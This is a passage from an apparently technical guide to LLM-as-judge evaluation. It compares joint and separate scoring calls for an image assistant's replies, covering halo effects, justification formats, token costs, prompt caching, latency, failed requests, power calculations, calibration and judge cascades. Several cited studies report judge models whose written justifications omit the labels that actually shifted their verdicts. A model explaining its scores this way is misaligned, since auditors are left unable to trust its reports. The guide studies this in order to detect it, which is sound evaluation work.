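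The reply format should constrain the score and leave the justification as free text. Small judges may need to reason before they are given an output format. When Fan let models solve the problem in prose and then convert the solution to JSON, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a second call for the formatting significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2. Scoring a kitchen photo takes less reasoning than competition maths, so a judge may lose much less accuracy to formatting, but these studies don't show how much.

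### One shared justification or one per dimension?

A shared justification is shorter, but it makes halo more likely and harder to detect. If the judge writes "A helpful, courteous answer with a few extra cautions" and then three scores, each score follows the same favourable summary, and an auditor can't tell which words support the over-alerting score. With one justification per dimension, the auditor can compare each score with its own reasons. In a joint call, though, the judge's earlier reasons remain in its context when it writes the later ones.

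A reasonable compromise is to record the image evidence once and give each dimension its own justification. Whether the knife is in its block is the same fact for every dimension, but it matters more to some than to others. This argument is based on how the calls work, since none of these studies compared the two layouts directly.

The justifications can be short. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges wrote an average of 65.3 words per rationale in separate calls and 32.9 in joint calls. The longer rationales covered slightly more of the human annotators' reasons (31.1% versus 29.4%), but they implied the human verdict less often. One or two sentences about specific words or objects should be enough for the kitchen rubric.

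### Do justifications reflect what drove the score?

A judge can rely on something its justification never mentions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual answers, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but none of its justifications mentioned them. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, again without a mention. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its justifications for factual answers, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found that justifications never mentioned the labels that shifted the verdicts.

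Marioriyad and colleagues' reply format put the choice before the reason, so the written reason could not have informed the choice. Their results are therefore a fair test of justifications written after the score, but they may exaggerate the problem for those written before it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a stricter procedure with five small open models. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotes from the texts, then scored from those notes alone, without changing them. In most tests, the two summaries being compared were paraphrases by the same model, so labels about their origin should not have mattered. When the researchers showed false labels and then corrected them, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that scored from fixed notes.

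Naming the criteria alone didn't achieve this. Judges with a list of criteria but no locked notes still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts, and padding one summary with extra words influenced them even more than it influenced judges without the list. This may be partly because the printed prompt for that version puts the verdict before the explanation. The locked procedure also changed several things at once, so its benefit can't be credited to field order alone, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The kitchen schema adopts the quotes and the early evidence, but in a single reply the judge can still choose evidence to fit a score it was already likely to give.

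A justification can match its score even when the score is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read 390 judge rationales without seeing the replies and say which verdict each implied. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. Checking that the justification fits the score would therefore miss most of these errors.

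### Using justifications in an audit

Justifications are still useful as lists of claims that someone can check. If the over-alerting justification mentions a boiling kettle and the photo shows a cold one, the auditor knows the judge misread the photo. If the facts are right but the score is too low, the cause is more likely the rubric or how the judge uses the scale. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), models graded science teaching materials, and for earth science, reviewers agreed with about 86% of the reasoning but only about 65% of the scores. With results like these, describing the score levels more clearly may help more than changing the judge.

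An audit should reward specific reasons. Under the audit prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a rationale passes only if it names a substantive strength or weakness, so general remarks such as "more accurate" fail. By this standard, "warns about a knife that is in its block" would pass, but "somewhat over-cautious" would not.

A team with written human reasons can also count how many of them the judge found. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) matches each human reason with at most one of the judge's reasons, so a single vague statement can't count several times. Suppose a person gives three reasons for an over-alerting score of 4: the knife is in its block, the kettle is off its base, and the answer is still easy to find. A judge that writes only "unnecessary warnings about kitchen objects" could match at most one of them, even if it also gives a 4. Mikhailov and colleagues'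 results suggest that this comparison can help find errors. Rationales for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning, compared with 21% to 23% for wrong verdicts.

None of these checks shows what caused the score. Finding the cause requires a test with matched photos, such as two photos of the same shelf, one with the knife loose and one with it in its block.

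## How much money and time does one call save?

For three dimensions and a small photo, a joint call costs about 60% as much as three separate calls. Storing the photo between calls reduces the saving, while using a large photo or a video increases it. Separate calls can be faster if a team sends them all at once. The measured costs and times below come from text judges, and the figures for photos and video are calculated from providers' published rules.

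### A formula for the cost

Providers charge for each token, at one price for input and a higher one for output. Let S be the number of input tokens that every call needs, which here means the photo, the question, the assistant's reply and any general instructions. Let R be the rubric tokens per dimension, O the output tokens per dimension including hidden reasoning, and K the number of dimensions. With an input price of p and an output price of q per token, the costs are

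joint call: p · (S + K · R) + q · K · O

separate calls: p · K · (S + R) + q · K · O

Separate calls cost p · (K − 1) · S more than one joint call because they send the shared input K − 1 more times. This assumes that the judge writes the same amount of output either way, which is only approximately true of real judges.

Suppose the kitchen request has 1,500 shared tokens, each rubric has 200 tokens, the judge writes 150 tokens per dimension, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The table gives costs as multiples of the price of one input token.

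| | Joint call | Three separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, question and reply | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Rubrics | 600 | 600 |
| Output (450 tokens at five times the price) | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Total | 4,350 | 7,350 |

Three separate calls cost 1.69 times as much as one joint call. The ratio is below three because only the shared input is sent three times, while the rubrics and the output cost the same either way. As the shared input makes up more of the total, the ratio approaches K, the number of separate calls. With a video of 30,000 shared tokens, it is 2.83.

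A realistic ratio of output price to input price is five. Every Claude model on the price list in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* has this ratio, and so does Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the latter, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026. Both Gemini prices double on January 1, 2027, so the ratio stays the same.

At the 2026 prices and the token counts above, scoring 100,000 kitchen replies with Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $326 in joint calls and $551 in separate calls. The same work would cost $1,740 or $2,940 with Claude Opus 5.5, and $44 or $74 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The judge therefore affects the bill far more than whether the calls are joint or separate. Google also halves the price of requests sent as a batch, so a team that can wait for its results could make the separate Gemini calls for $276, less than the joint calls cost at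 the standard price.

### How many tokens is a photo?

To convert an image to tokens, OpenAI counts the 32-by-32-pixel patches needed to cover it and, for its recent models, multiplies the count by 1.2. A photo of 1024 by 1024 pixels needs 1,024 patches, or 1,229 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* prices it at about half a cent, based on $4 per million tokens. In the kitchen example, the photo would leave 271 of the 1,500 shared tokens for the question and the reply.

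Phone photos are usually much larger. GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at full size unless the request specifies less detail, so a photo of 4032 by 3024 pixels needs 11,970 patches. The next table applies OpenAI's rules to that photo, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Detail setting | Image tokens | Cost of separate calls relative to a joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 231 | 1.30 |
| High | up to 3,000 | up to 2.07 |
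| Original (the default) | 14,364 | 2.67 |

Reducing the image detail saves money with both joint and separate calls, and with a large photo it can save more than switching to a joint call. Three separate calls at the high setting cost at most 12,663 units for the kitchen reply, compared with 17,485 for one joint call at the original size. But a smaller image may not show clearly whether the knife is in its block. OpenAI recommends the original size for reading text and finding small objects, and a kitchen shelf with labelled tins requires both.

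### Paying less for the same photo

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes anything. With prompt caching, the provider saves the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins in exactly the same way. The provider then charges less for the repeated part, which can include images.

If the second and third calls read the 1,500 shared tokens at a tenth of the normal price, the shared part costs 1,800 units in total, and separate calls cost only 1.07 times as much as a joint call. But OpenAI and Anthropic charge extra when they first store the prompt. These are the rules in December 2026, with prices relative to ordinary input.

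| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Anthropic | Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens on the newest models, up to 4,096 on older ones | 4,096 tokens |
| Storing the prompt | 1.25 | 1.25 | No extra charge listed for automatic caching |
| Reading it again | 0.1, or 0.05 on two GPT-6.1 models | 0.1 on most models, 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Shortest default lifetime | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Not stated |

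The kitchen request's 1,500 tokens are enough for caching with OpenAI and with Anthropic's newest models, but too few for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An earlier version of Google's *Context caching* warned that automatic caching did not guarantee savings.

The next table shows what these rules do to the cost of three separate calls, again relative to one uncached joint call.

| How the separate calls use the cache | 1,500 shared tokens | 30,000 shared tokens |
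|---|---|---|
| No cache | 1.69 | 2.83 |
| Two reads at 0.1, no charge for storing | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Storing at 1.25, then two reads at 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Storing at 1.25, then two reads at 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| All three calls store the prompt and none reads it | 1.95 | 3.51 |

The last row can happen when a team sends all three calls at the same moment. Anthropic makes a stored prompt available only once the first response has started, so the team may pay to store the photo three times without reusing it. The team can avoid this by starting one call, waiting until its response begins, and then sending the other two. OpenAI also offers a preparatory request that stores the prompt without generating a reply, so that all three calls can then run together and read the stored photo. If OpenAI charges the usual storage rate for that request, the total is 1.19 times the cost of a joint call.

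A later request also can't always reuse a stored prompt. OpenAI keeps the prompt on individual machines, and heavy traffic can send the request to a different one. Teams should therefore check the cached token count the provider reports with each response before relying on the lower ratios.

### What to put first in the prompt

A cache can reuse only the part of the prompt before the first difference. For separate calls, the photo, question and reply should therefore come first, followed by the rubric for one dimension. If the rubric comes first, the prompts differ before the photo, so the photo is billed at full price in every call.

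The team also has to place an explicit marker where the shared part of the prompt ends, which OpenAI and Anthropic both allow. By default, OpenAI's recent models store the prompt up to the end of the latest user message, and Anthropic's automatic caching stores it up to the last block. If that message or block contains the rubric, the rubric is stored with the photo, and the next call, which has a different rubric, can't reuse the photo.

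Tool definitions are easy to overlook because they come before the messages in the prompt. If the judge returns its score through a tool whose field is called "tone" in one call and "over_alerting" in the next, the prompts differ before the photo. All three calls can use a single definition with a field called "score".

The order of scoring matters too. If a team scores all 10,000 photos for helpfulness, then for tone, then for over-alerting, the stored version of the first photo will probably have expired by the time the team returns to it. Scoring all three dimensions of one photo before moving to the next avoids this.

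Joint calls can also use a cache, but for the rubric instead of the photo, because each photo appears in only one request. The rubric should therefore come first in the prompt. OpenAI recommends this order in its own example of a judge, where every request has the same rubric and a new conversation to grade. The three kitchen rubrics total only 600 tokens, below OpenAI's caching minimum of 1,024. Adding scored example replies to reach that minimum would cut the cost of a joint call by about 11%, because in each later request the 1,024 cached tokens would cost only as much as about 102 uncached ones. The examples may also change the scores, so the team should check their effect before keeping them.

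### What the text judges cost

Rao and Callison-Burch also recorded tokens and costs in their comparison on text, where average accuracy barely changed for most judges and panels. Separate calls required 5,003 requests, 4.9 times the 1,021 required by joint calls. In the table, figures for separate calls come before the arrow and those for joint calls after it.

| Judge | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost | Separate ÷ joint |
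|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.1 → 3.9 | 0.87 → 0.57 | $1.84 → $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.0 → 3.7 | 3.30 → 2.33 | $20.59 → $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.2 → 3.7 | 4.25 → 2.94 | $4.18 → $3.40 | 1.23 |

Separate calls raised costs far less than they raised the number of requests, mainly because the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. That output made up 56% of Luna's bill for separate calls, 60% of Gemini's and 79% of DeepSeek's. Input also rose less than the number of requests, because each joint request was about 1.6 times as long as a separate one.

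The joint calls saved some output because the judges reasoned less. Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens as in separate calls, and Gemini and DeepSeek used about a third fewer. Presumably a judge that handles all the criteria together doesn't have to work through the text again for each one. The visible replies changed less, and Gemini's grew by 19%. Based on Gemini's token counts and prices, about 60% of its cost saving came from input and 40% from output.

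Hidden reasoning also changes the costs in the kitchen example. If the judge uses 600 hidden reasoning tokens in each of the three separate calls and 1,200 in the joint call, a third fewer in total, the separate calls cost 16,350 units and the joint call 10,350, a ratio of 1.58. If the second and third calls read the photo from a cache at a tenth of the price, with no charge for storage, the ratio falls only to 1.32, compared with 1.07 without hidden reasoning. Prompt caching doesn't discount output, so it can't remove the cost of the extra reasoning.

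Caching had already reduced the cost of Luna's separate calls. OpenAI served 79.7% of their input tokens from its cache, but almost all of those tokens belonged to the general instructions that opened every request. The criterion came next, followed by the text to be graded, so requests about the same text differed before the text began. In all but three requests, OpenAI charged the full price for the text, plus a little more for storing it, although no later request could reuse it.

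Without any cached tokens, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint calls. No cached tokens were reported for Gemini in either arrangement, probably because its requests were too short to cache. They averaged about 2,200 input tokens in separate calls and 3,600 in joint calls, and Google's current minimum for caching is 4,096.

DeepSeek's ratio of 1.23 is the least reliable of the three because the joint calls were made later, through a more expensive mix of hosting companies. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

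The relative cost of separate calls rose with the number of criteria, but more slowly. On HealthBench, with two criteria per text on average, Gemini's separate calls cost 1.33 times as much as its joint calls. On whole conversations, with ten criteria each, separate calls cost 2.47 times as much, although they took ten times as many requests.

These ratios may be too low for a judge that sees images. The texts in this study were fairly short, and a full-size phone photo can use more tokens than an entire joint request did. A team that sends full-size photos should expect higher ratios without a working cache, and possibly lower ones if the cache covers the photo.

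Some teams could spend the savings on repeated joint calls, which reduce run-to-run noise. For the 30,000-token video, two joint calls cost 65,700 units, compared with 92,850 for one set of uncached separate calls. For the small photo, two joint calls cost more than the three separate calls.

### Waiting time

How long a call takes depends mostly on how much the judge writes. Suppose a judge needs one second to read the kitchen request and then writes 50 tokens per second. A joint call with 450 output tokens takes 10 seconds. Three separate calls with 150 output tokens each take 4 seconds if they run at the same time, so they can finish before the joint call even if they cost more. If they run one after another, they take 12 seconds.

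Burleigh (2025), in *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation*, timed a text judge that scored answers on six dimensions, such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. The test used two answers to each of 32 questions from MT Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Six simultaneous calls took about 38% less time than one joint call, by the median difference.

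The judge wrote much more about each dimension when it scored them separately. Median output rose from 518 tokens for the joint call to 1,270 for the six separate calls combined, or about 210 per call, which is two-fifths the length of the joint reply. Median input rose from 807 to 2,751 tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, these medians make the six separate calls about 2.7 times as expensive as the joint call.

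Burleigh ran this small experiment once, and the program finished all the joint calls before starting the separate ones, so a change in the provider's speed between the two sets could have affected the result. The experiment also didn't test whether the scores were accurate or whether the longer assessments improved them.

Rao and Callison-Burch's total running times don't show how much time a joint call saves, because on most panels their program sent 16 to 32 separate requests at a time but only 8 joint ones. The times for individual joint calls varied widely. DeepSeek's median was between 6.5 and 30.1 seconds, depending on the panel, but on the learner essays one joint call in ten took more than two minutes.

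Uneven response times also affect simultaneous calls, because a set of scores is complete only when the slowest call finishes. If each of three calls independently has a 10% chance of being very slow, about 27% of sets will wait for at least one slow call. Separate replies are shorter and so may be slow less often, which would offset some of this delay.

For large jobs, the provider's limit on tokens per minute may matter more than the speed of any one call. OpenAI counts cached tokens towards this limit even though it charges less for them. In the kitchen example, separate calls use 5,100 input tokens per reply and a joint call uses 2,100. A team at its limit would process fewer than half as many replies per minute with separate calls, even if caching made them almost as cheap as joint calls.

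Waiting time matters most when the next step depends on the score, for example when an app checks a reply for needless warnings before reading it aloud. A team that scores last week's replies overnight has little reason to pay for faster results.

### Failed requests

If a joint reply is cut off or never arrives, every score for that item is lost, whereas a failed separate call loses only one score. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, Luna and Gemini had no failures, but DeepSeek had some with both joint and separate calls.

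| DeepSeek | Separate calls | Joint calls |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,003 | 1,021 |
| Failed requests | 9 (0.18%) | 5 (0.49%) |
| Verdicts lost with them | 9 | 24 |
| Verdicts missing or duplicated in an otherwise usable reply | none | 2 |
| All lost verdicts | 9 (0.18%) | 26 (0.52%) |

Four of the five failed joint requests ran for a long time and returned nothing, and the fifth returned JSON that was cut off partway. Joint calls failed at a higher rate, but scoring the dimensions together may not be the cause, because there were so few failures and the hosting companies differed between the two dates. Still, a longer reply plausibly has more chances to fail.

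If joint and separate calls fail equally often, they lose the same number of scores on average. Suppose 0.5% of calls fail, and a team scores 10,000 kitchen replies on three dimensions. With joint calls, it loses all three scores for 50 replies. With separate calls, it also loses 150 scores, but they are spread over about 149 replies. Separate calls are better if the team uses each dimension by itself, because a reply with a missing tone score still has its over-alerting score. If the team needs all three scores for a composite, separate calls leave about three times as many replies incomplete.

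At this rate, resending the failed requests adds only about 0.5% to the bill in either arrangement, assuming the provider charges for failed attempts. It also adds waiting time, which matters for live use.

Failed requests do more harm when the software records them as real scores. Three of DeepSeek's nine failed separate requests were on yes-or-no criteria, and the grading software recorded each one as a verdict that the text did not meet the criterion. The same mistake in the kitchen rubric could turn a failed request into a score of 1, which is the worst score for helpfulness and the best for over-alerting. Code should therefore leave the score blank when a request fails and count these failures separately from "cannot_assess" answers.

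## How can a team test the choice on its own data?

A team can score the same replies with joint and separate calls and compare both sets of scores with human labels. Published results can't replace this test, because the effect of a joint call depends on the judge and on the replies. The test has six steps:

1. Collect replies and have people score each dimension.
2. Fix the model version, rubric text, image size and reply format.
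3. Score every reply twice in each arrangement.
4. Vary the order of the dimensions in the joint calls.
5. Repeat part of the test with the wrong photo and with no photo.
6. Compare accuracy, correlations, over-alerting errors, severity and cost.

Testing 630 of the kitchen assistant's replies would take 5,040 requests. These would cost about $11 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and small photos at 2026 prices, so most of the expense would be the human labels.

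### Replies and labels

The people labelling the replies should see the photo but not the judge's scores. They should score one dimension for all replies before starting the next. If they give all three scores for a reply together, the halo effect can bias their labels, and a joint call with a similar bias will look more accurate than it is.

Two people should score each reply independently, because their agreement gives a realistic target for the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend separating the items raters agree on from those they disagree on, before interpreting a judge's errors.

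The replies should come from two groups. The first is a random sample of real replies, which shows how the judge does on everyday material. The second contains replies with conflicting scores, which the team could define as a 4 or 5 on one dimension and a 1 or 2 on another, after reversing the over-alerting score. The kitchen reply qualifies because it scores 5 for tone and, after reversal, 2 for over-alerting.

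If real conflicts are rare, the team can create some by adding needless warnings to good replies or rewriting correct replies curtly. People should then label the edited replies like any others. The team should keep the results for edited and unedited replies separate, since adding conflicts changes the average.

Average accuracy can hide a specific weakness. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested *Autorubric* on text conversations, Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of replies correctly 81% of the time, but it recognized only 14% of the overlong ones, compared with 70% of the overly short ones. A judge could likewise be accurate on average but miss most needless warnings.

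### Running both arrangements

The joint and separate calls should differ only in how they group the dimensions. If the joint call requires a justification before each score, the separate calls should too. The team should also interleave the two kinds of call, so that an unannounced model update affects both equally.

Running both the joint and the separate calls twice shows how much of the difference between them is noise. Suppose the over-alerting score changes on 10% of replies between the two joint runs and on 14% between the two separate runs, an average of 12%. If joint and separate runs differ on 20% of replies, averaged over the four possible pairings, grouping the dimensions adds 8 percentage points. Repeating only the joint calls would give a baseline of 10%, which is too low because the separate calls are noisier.

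The test should use the temperature the team plans to use in practice. In Sunkavalli's text-only essay study, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge.

Three dimensions can be listed in six orders, so the team can use each order for 105 of the 630 replies. Over-alerting then comes first for 210 replies and last for another 210. At 70% accuracy, the difference between those groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so only a large order effect would be clear. Scoring each reply in two opposite orders is a more sensitive test, because it compares each reply with itself. When the team repeats a joint call to measure noise, it should keep the order the same, or the result will also include any order effect.

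### Checking that the photo matters

For the image control, the judge scores a subset of the replies three times: with the correct photo, with another reply's photo and with no photo. Zou and colleagues define the Image Reliance Score as accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. In their pairwise tests, this score was higher when the less informative answer was the better one. A team should therefore calculate it separately for replies with needless warnings, where the photo ought to matter most.

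Removing the photo isn't enough. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges on whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were literal or figurative in 200 sentences, with instructions to ignore any image. Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with people barely changed, from 54.4% without an image to 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one.

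Adding an image therefore changed many labels, but it mattered little which image was added. A kitchen judge could show the same instability, although judging over-alerting requires the image and the idiom task does not. Comparing the correct photo with a swapped one avoids the problem because both calls include a photo.

The tone score is a further check because it should hardly change when the photo does. If tone and over-alerting change equally often, the changes in over-alerting are weak evidence that the judge is checking the photo. Swapping in another kitchen is a harder test than swapping in a street, and matched images of the same shelf are harder still. If the judge fails, asking it directly about the knife helps show whether it misread the photo or read it correctly but did not use it. Park and colleagues distinguished these two errors.

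### What to compute

| Measure | How to calculate it in each arrangement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy per dimension | Share of scores that match the human score, and share within one level |
| Accuracy on conflicts | Share of conflict replies with every dimension scored correctly |
| Excess correlation | For each pair of dimensions, the judge's correlation minus the human one |
| Missed over-alerting | Among replies that people score 3 or more, the share that the judge scores 1 or 2 |
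| False alarms on over-alerting | Among replies that people score 1 or 2, the share that the judge scores 3 or more |
| Severity | The judge's mean score minus the human mean, for each dimension |
| Cost per usable score | Total bill, including retries, divided by the number of usable scores |

The two over-alerting errors need separate figures. In this invented example, people find over-alerting in 90 of 630 replies.

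| | Over-alerting missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint calls | 45 of 90 (50%) | 27 of 540 (5%) | 558 of 630 (88.6%) |
| Separate calls | 27 of 90 (30%) | 43 of 540 (8%) | 560 of 630 (88.9%) |

The joint and separate calls have almost the same overall accuracy, but the joint calls miss half of the over-cautious replies. The separate calls catch 18 more of these replies but raise 16 more false alarms, so the better choice depends on what the team does with the scores.

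A team can compare the correlations between the judge's scores with those between human scores on the same replies. Suppose helpfulness and tone correlate at 0.3 in the human scores, 0.5 in the judge's separate calls and 0.7 in its joint calls. Scoring the two dimensions together can explain the increase from 0.5 to 0.7. Random noise lowers correlations, so the team should compare single judge scores with single human scores, or averages with averages. This comparison is simpler than calculating residual halo, and it is adequate when all the scores are for the same replies.

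A score is unusable if it is missing or malformed, or if the judge returns "cannot_assess" for a photo that people could read. In the earlier cost example, a joint call costs 4,350 units and returns three scores. If 2% of them are unusable, each usable score costs about 1,480 units.

### How many replies are enough?

Both arrangements score the same replies, so the comparison is paired. For each dimension, McNemar's test compares the number of replies that only the joint call scores correctly with the number that only the separate call scores correctly. Replies that both arrangements score correctly, or both score incorrectly, don't help show which is more accurate.

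*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, gives the smallest difference that such a test can reliably detect:

d = 2.802 · √(p / n)

Here n is the number of items and p is the share on which exactly one of the two methods is correct. The constant is 1.960 + 0.842. The first number allows a 5% chance of a false positive, and the second gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. Solving for n gives

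n = 7.85 · p / d²

If p is 20% and the team wants to detect a 5-point difference, n is 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or about 630 replies. Exactly one of the two arrangements would be right on about 126 of those replies. With a 5-point difference, one arrangement would be right on about 79 of the 126 and the other on about 47.

| Arrangements differ in correctness on | To detect 3 points | 5 points | 8 points |
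|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of replies | 870 | 310 | 120 |
| 20% of replies | 1,740 | 630 | 250 |
| 30% of replies | 2,620 | 940 | 370 |

A team doesn't know p in advance, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that calculations of this kind require an assumption about it. A pilot with about 100 replies can give a rough estimate of p. The share of scores that differ would overestimate p, because two different scores can both be wrong.

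Small tests can miss a useful difference. In the video audit, two methods differed in correctness on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest reliably detectable difference was 8.3 percentage points. A test needs even more items if the analysis ignores that both methods answered the same questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items.

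According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the ordinary and mid-p versions of the test detect differences considerably more often than the exact conditional version, which some software may use by default.

The 630 must be different replies. Three scores for each of 210 replies aren't 630 independent observations, because one misread photo can affect all three. The team should estimate the uncertainty of an average over dimensions by resampling whole replies, as Rao and Callison-Burch did with their texts. If several replies share a photo, the team should resample photos instead.

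A team that wants to save money with joint calls needs evidence that they don't reduce accuracy by much, and a non-significant result doesn't provide that. The team should set an acceptable loss in advance and check whether the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. With 630 replies and p at 20%, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. If the two measured accuracies are equal, the team can rule out a 5-point loss but not a 3-point one.

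The conflict group can be smaller if the team expects a larger effect. If one arrangement is right and the other wrong on 30% of conflict replies, a group of about 105 is enough to detect a 15-point difference in accuracy.

### Severity and changes of model

Two judges can correlate equally well with human scores and still give very different scores, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation. An offset does lower weighted kappa, but a low kappa doesn't show whether the cause was an offset or random error, or whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient.

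Sunkavalli's essay audit shows how large the problem can be. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the 12 judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 30 points above it, for Llama 3.3 70B. All 12 correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, and Claude's was slightly higher than Llama's.

Model updates also shifted the scores by more than chance would explain in all five comparisons between an older and a newer version. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on average, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A 133-point shift is about half a level on a 1-to-5 scale. Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, so an agreement statistic may help detect a shift, but the team would still have to measure its size and direction.

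Sunkavalli pre-registered the tests of severity and version shifts, but his tests of remedies were exploratory. All of these results come from text. The simplest remedy was to calculate a judge's average offset from human scores on some essays and subtract it from the judge's other scores.

| Human-scored essays used | Typical error on new essays, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
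| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the gain came from the first 10 essays. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about individual essays, which no constant correction can remove. Calibration also left many pass-or-fail decisions wrong. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Calibrating on 100 human-scored essays cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. A cutoff for over-alerting could also produce many wrong decisions after calibration.

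A change in severity alone can raise accuracy, so a team should also compare joint and separate calls after calibrating each on half of the replies and testing it on the other half. Each dimension needs its own correction, because a harsh judge scores helpfulness too low but over-alerting too high. A correction for one rubric format may also not suit another. When Sunkavalli's judges gave one holistic score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

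After the test, the team should keep some replies and score them again whenever the model changes. Sunkavalli simulated this with the essays, averaging three scores per essay and comparing the two model versions with a paired t-test. With 20 essays, this check detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth shift was only 19 points, and detecting it reliably required about 100 essays. Providers can also withdraw a model, as happened with one of the judges during the study, so the team should save the old scores in case it can't reproduce them.

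### Mixed designs

A team has options besides one joint call or three separate ones. If it cares most about over-alerting, it could score that alone and score helpfulness and tone together. It could also start with a joint call and make further calls only for doubtful replies. The costs below use the earlier example with a small photo and no caching.

| Design | Cost per reply, in units | Relative to one joint call |
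|---|---|---|
| One joint call | 4,350 | 1.00 |
| Joint call, then over-alerting alone for 30% of replies | 5,085 | 1.17 |
| Helpfulness and tone together, over-alerting alone | 5,850 | 1.34 |
| Three separate calls | 7,350 | 1.69 |

Neither Xiong and colleagues' image experiment nor Rao and Callison-Burch's text comparison included these mixed designs. The team can test the second design without extra calls by combining the joint and separate scores it has already recorded. Testing the third requires a new joint call with only two dimensions.

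If the team makes a second call only when the joint over-alerting score is a 2 or 3, close to the cutoff, it can miss over-cautious replies. Such a reply can get a 1 if the judge is lenient on over-alerting because it scored the answer and tone highly. Making a second call for every reply that contains a warning avoids this, and a text-only check can find those replies with little compute. The team should choose its rule for second calls on half of its data and test it on the other half, since a rule looks better on the replies used to choose it.

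Re-asking one dimension at a time also limits the number of repeated requests. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's text experiments, 38.1% of verdicts needed a second opinion, but they were spread over 81.9% of the texts. If the second opinion were a joint call, the team would have to resend most texts in full.

### Deferring to a second judge

Replies with uncertain scores can also go to a different model. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a cascade that starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one when the first judge's confidence is too low. Its confidence thresholds come with a statistical guarantee of agreement with people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which deals with factual text, adds a search for evidence when the judge is uncertain and sends the item to a person if doubt remains. For the kitchen reply, a closer crop of the kettle might take the place of the search,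 though that is only an analogy.

A cascade beats its second judge only if the first judge is more accurate on the verdicts it keeps:

gain over the second judge = share kept × (first judge's accuracy − second judge's accuracy, on the kept verdicts)

Rao and Callison-Burch tested such cascades on text. The first judge was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On the assistant replies, the cascade kept 85.5% of Jev's verdicts and sent the rest to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Jev was 7.6 points more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the verdicts it kept, so the cascade beat DeepSeek V4 Pro alone by 6.5 points. But the cascade was 1.4 points less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. A team should therefore compare a cascade with the team's best single judge as well as with the cascade's second judge.

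With the main set of language models as second judges and thresholds tested on new texts, the cascade's largest average gain over the best single judge across the nine panels was 1.5 points. On six panels, the cascade was less accurate than that judge. Saving money was a better reason to use a cascade, because on seven panels it could match the best language model for less than half the price.

The gains were small largely because the judges made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' answers on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 94.8%. Some of these may not be true errors, because the human raters disagreed on most of the texts that had several raters.

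Shared errors also weaken a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

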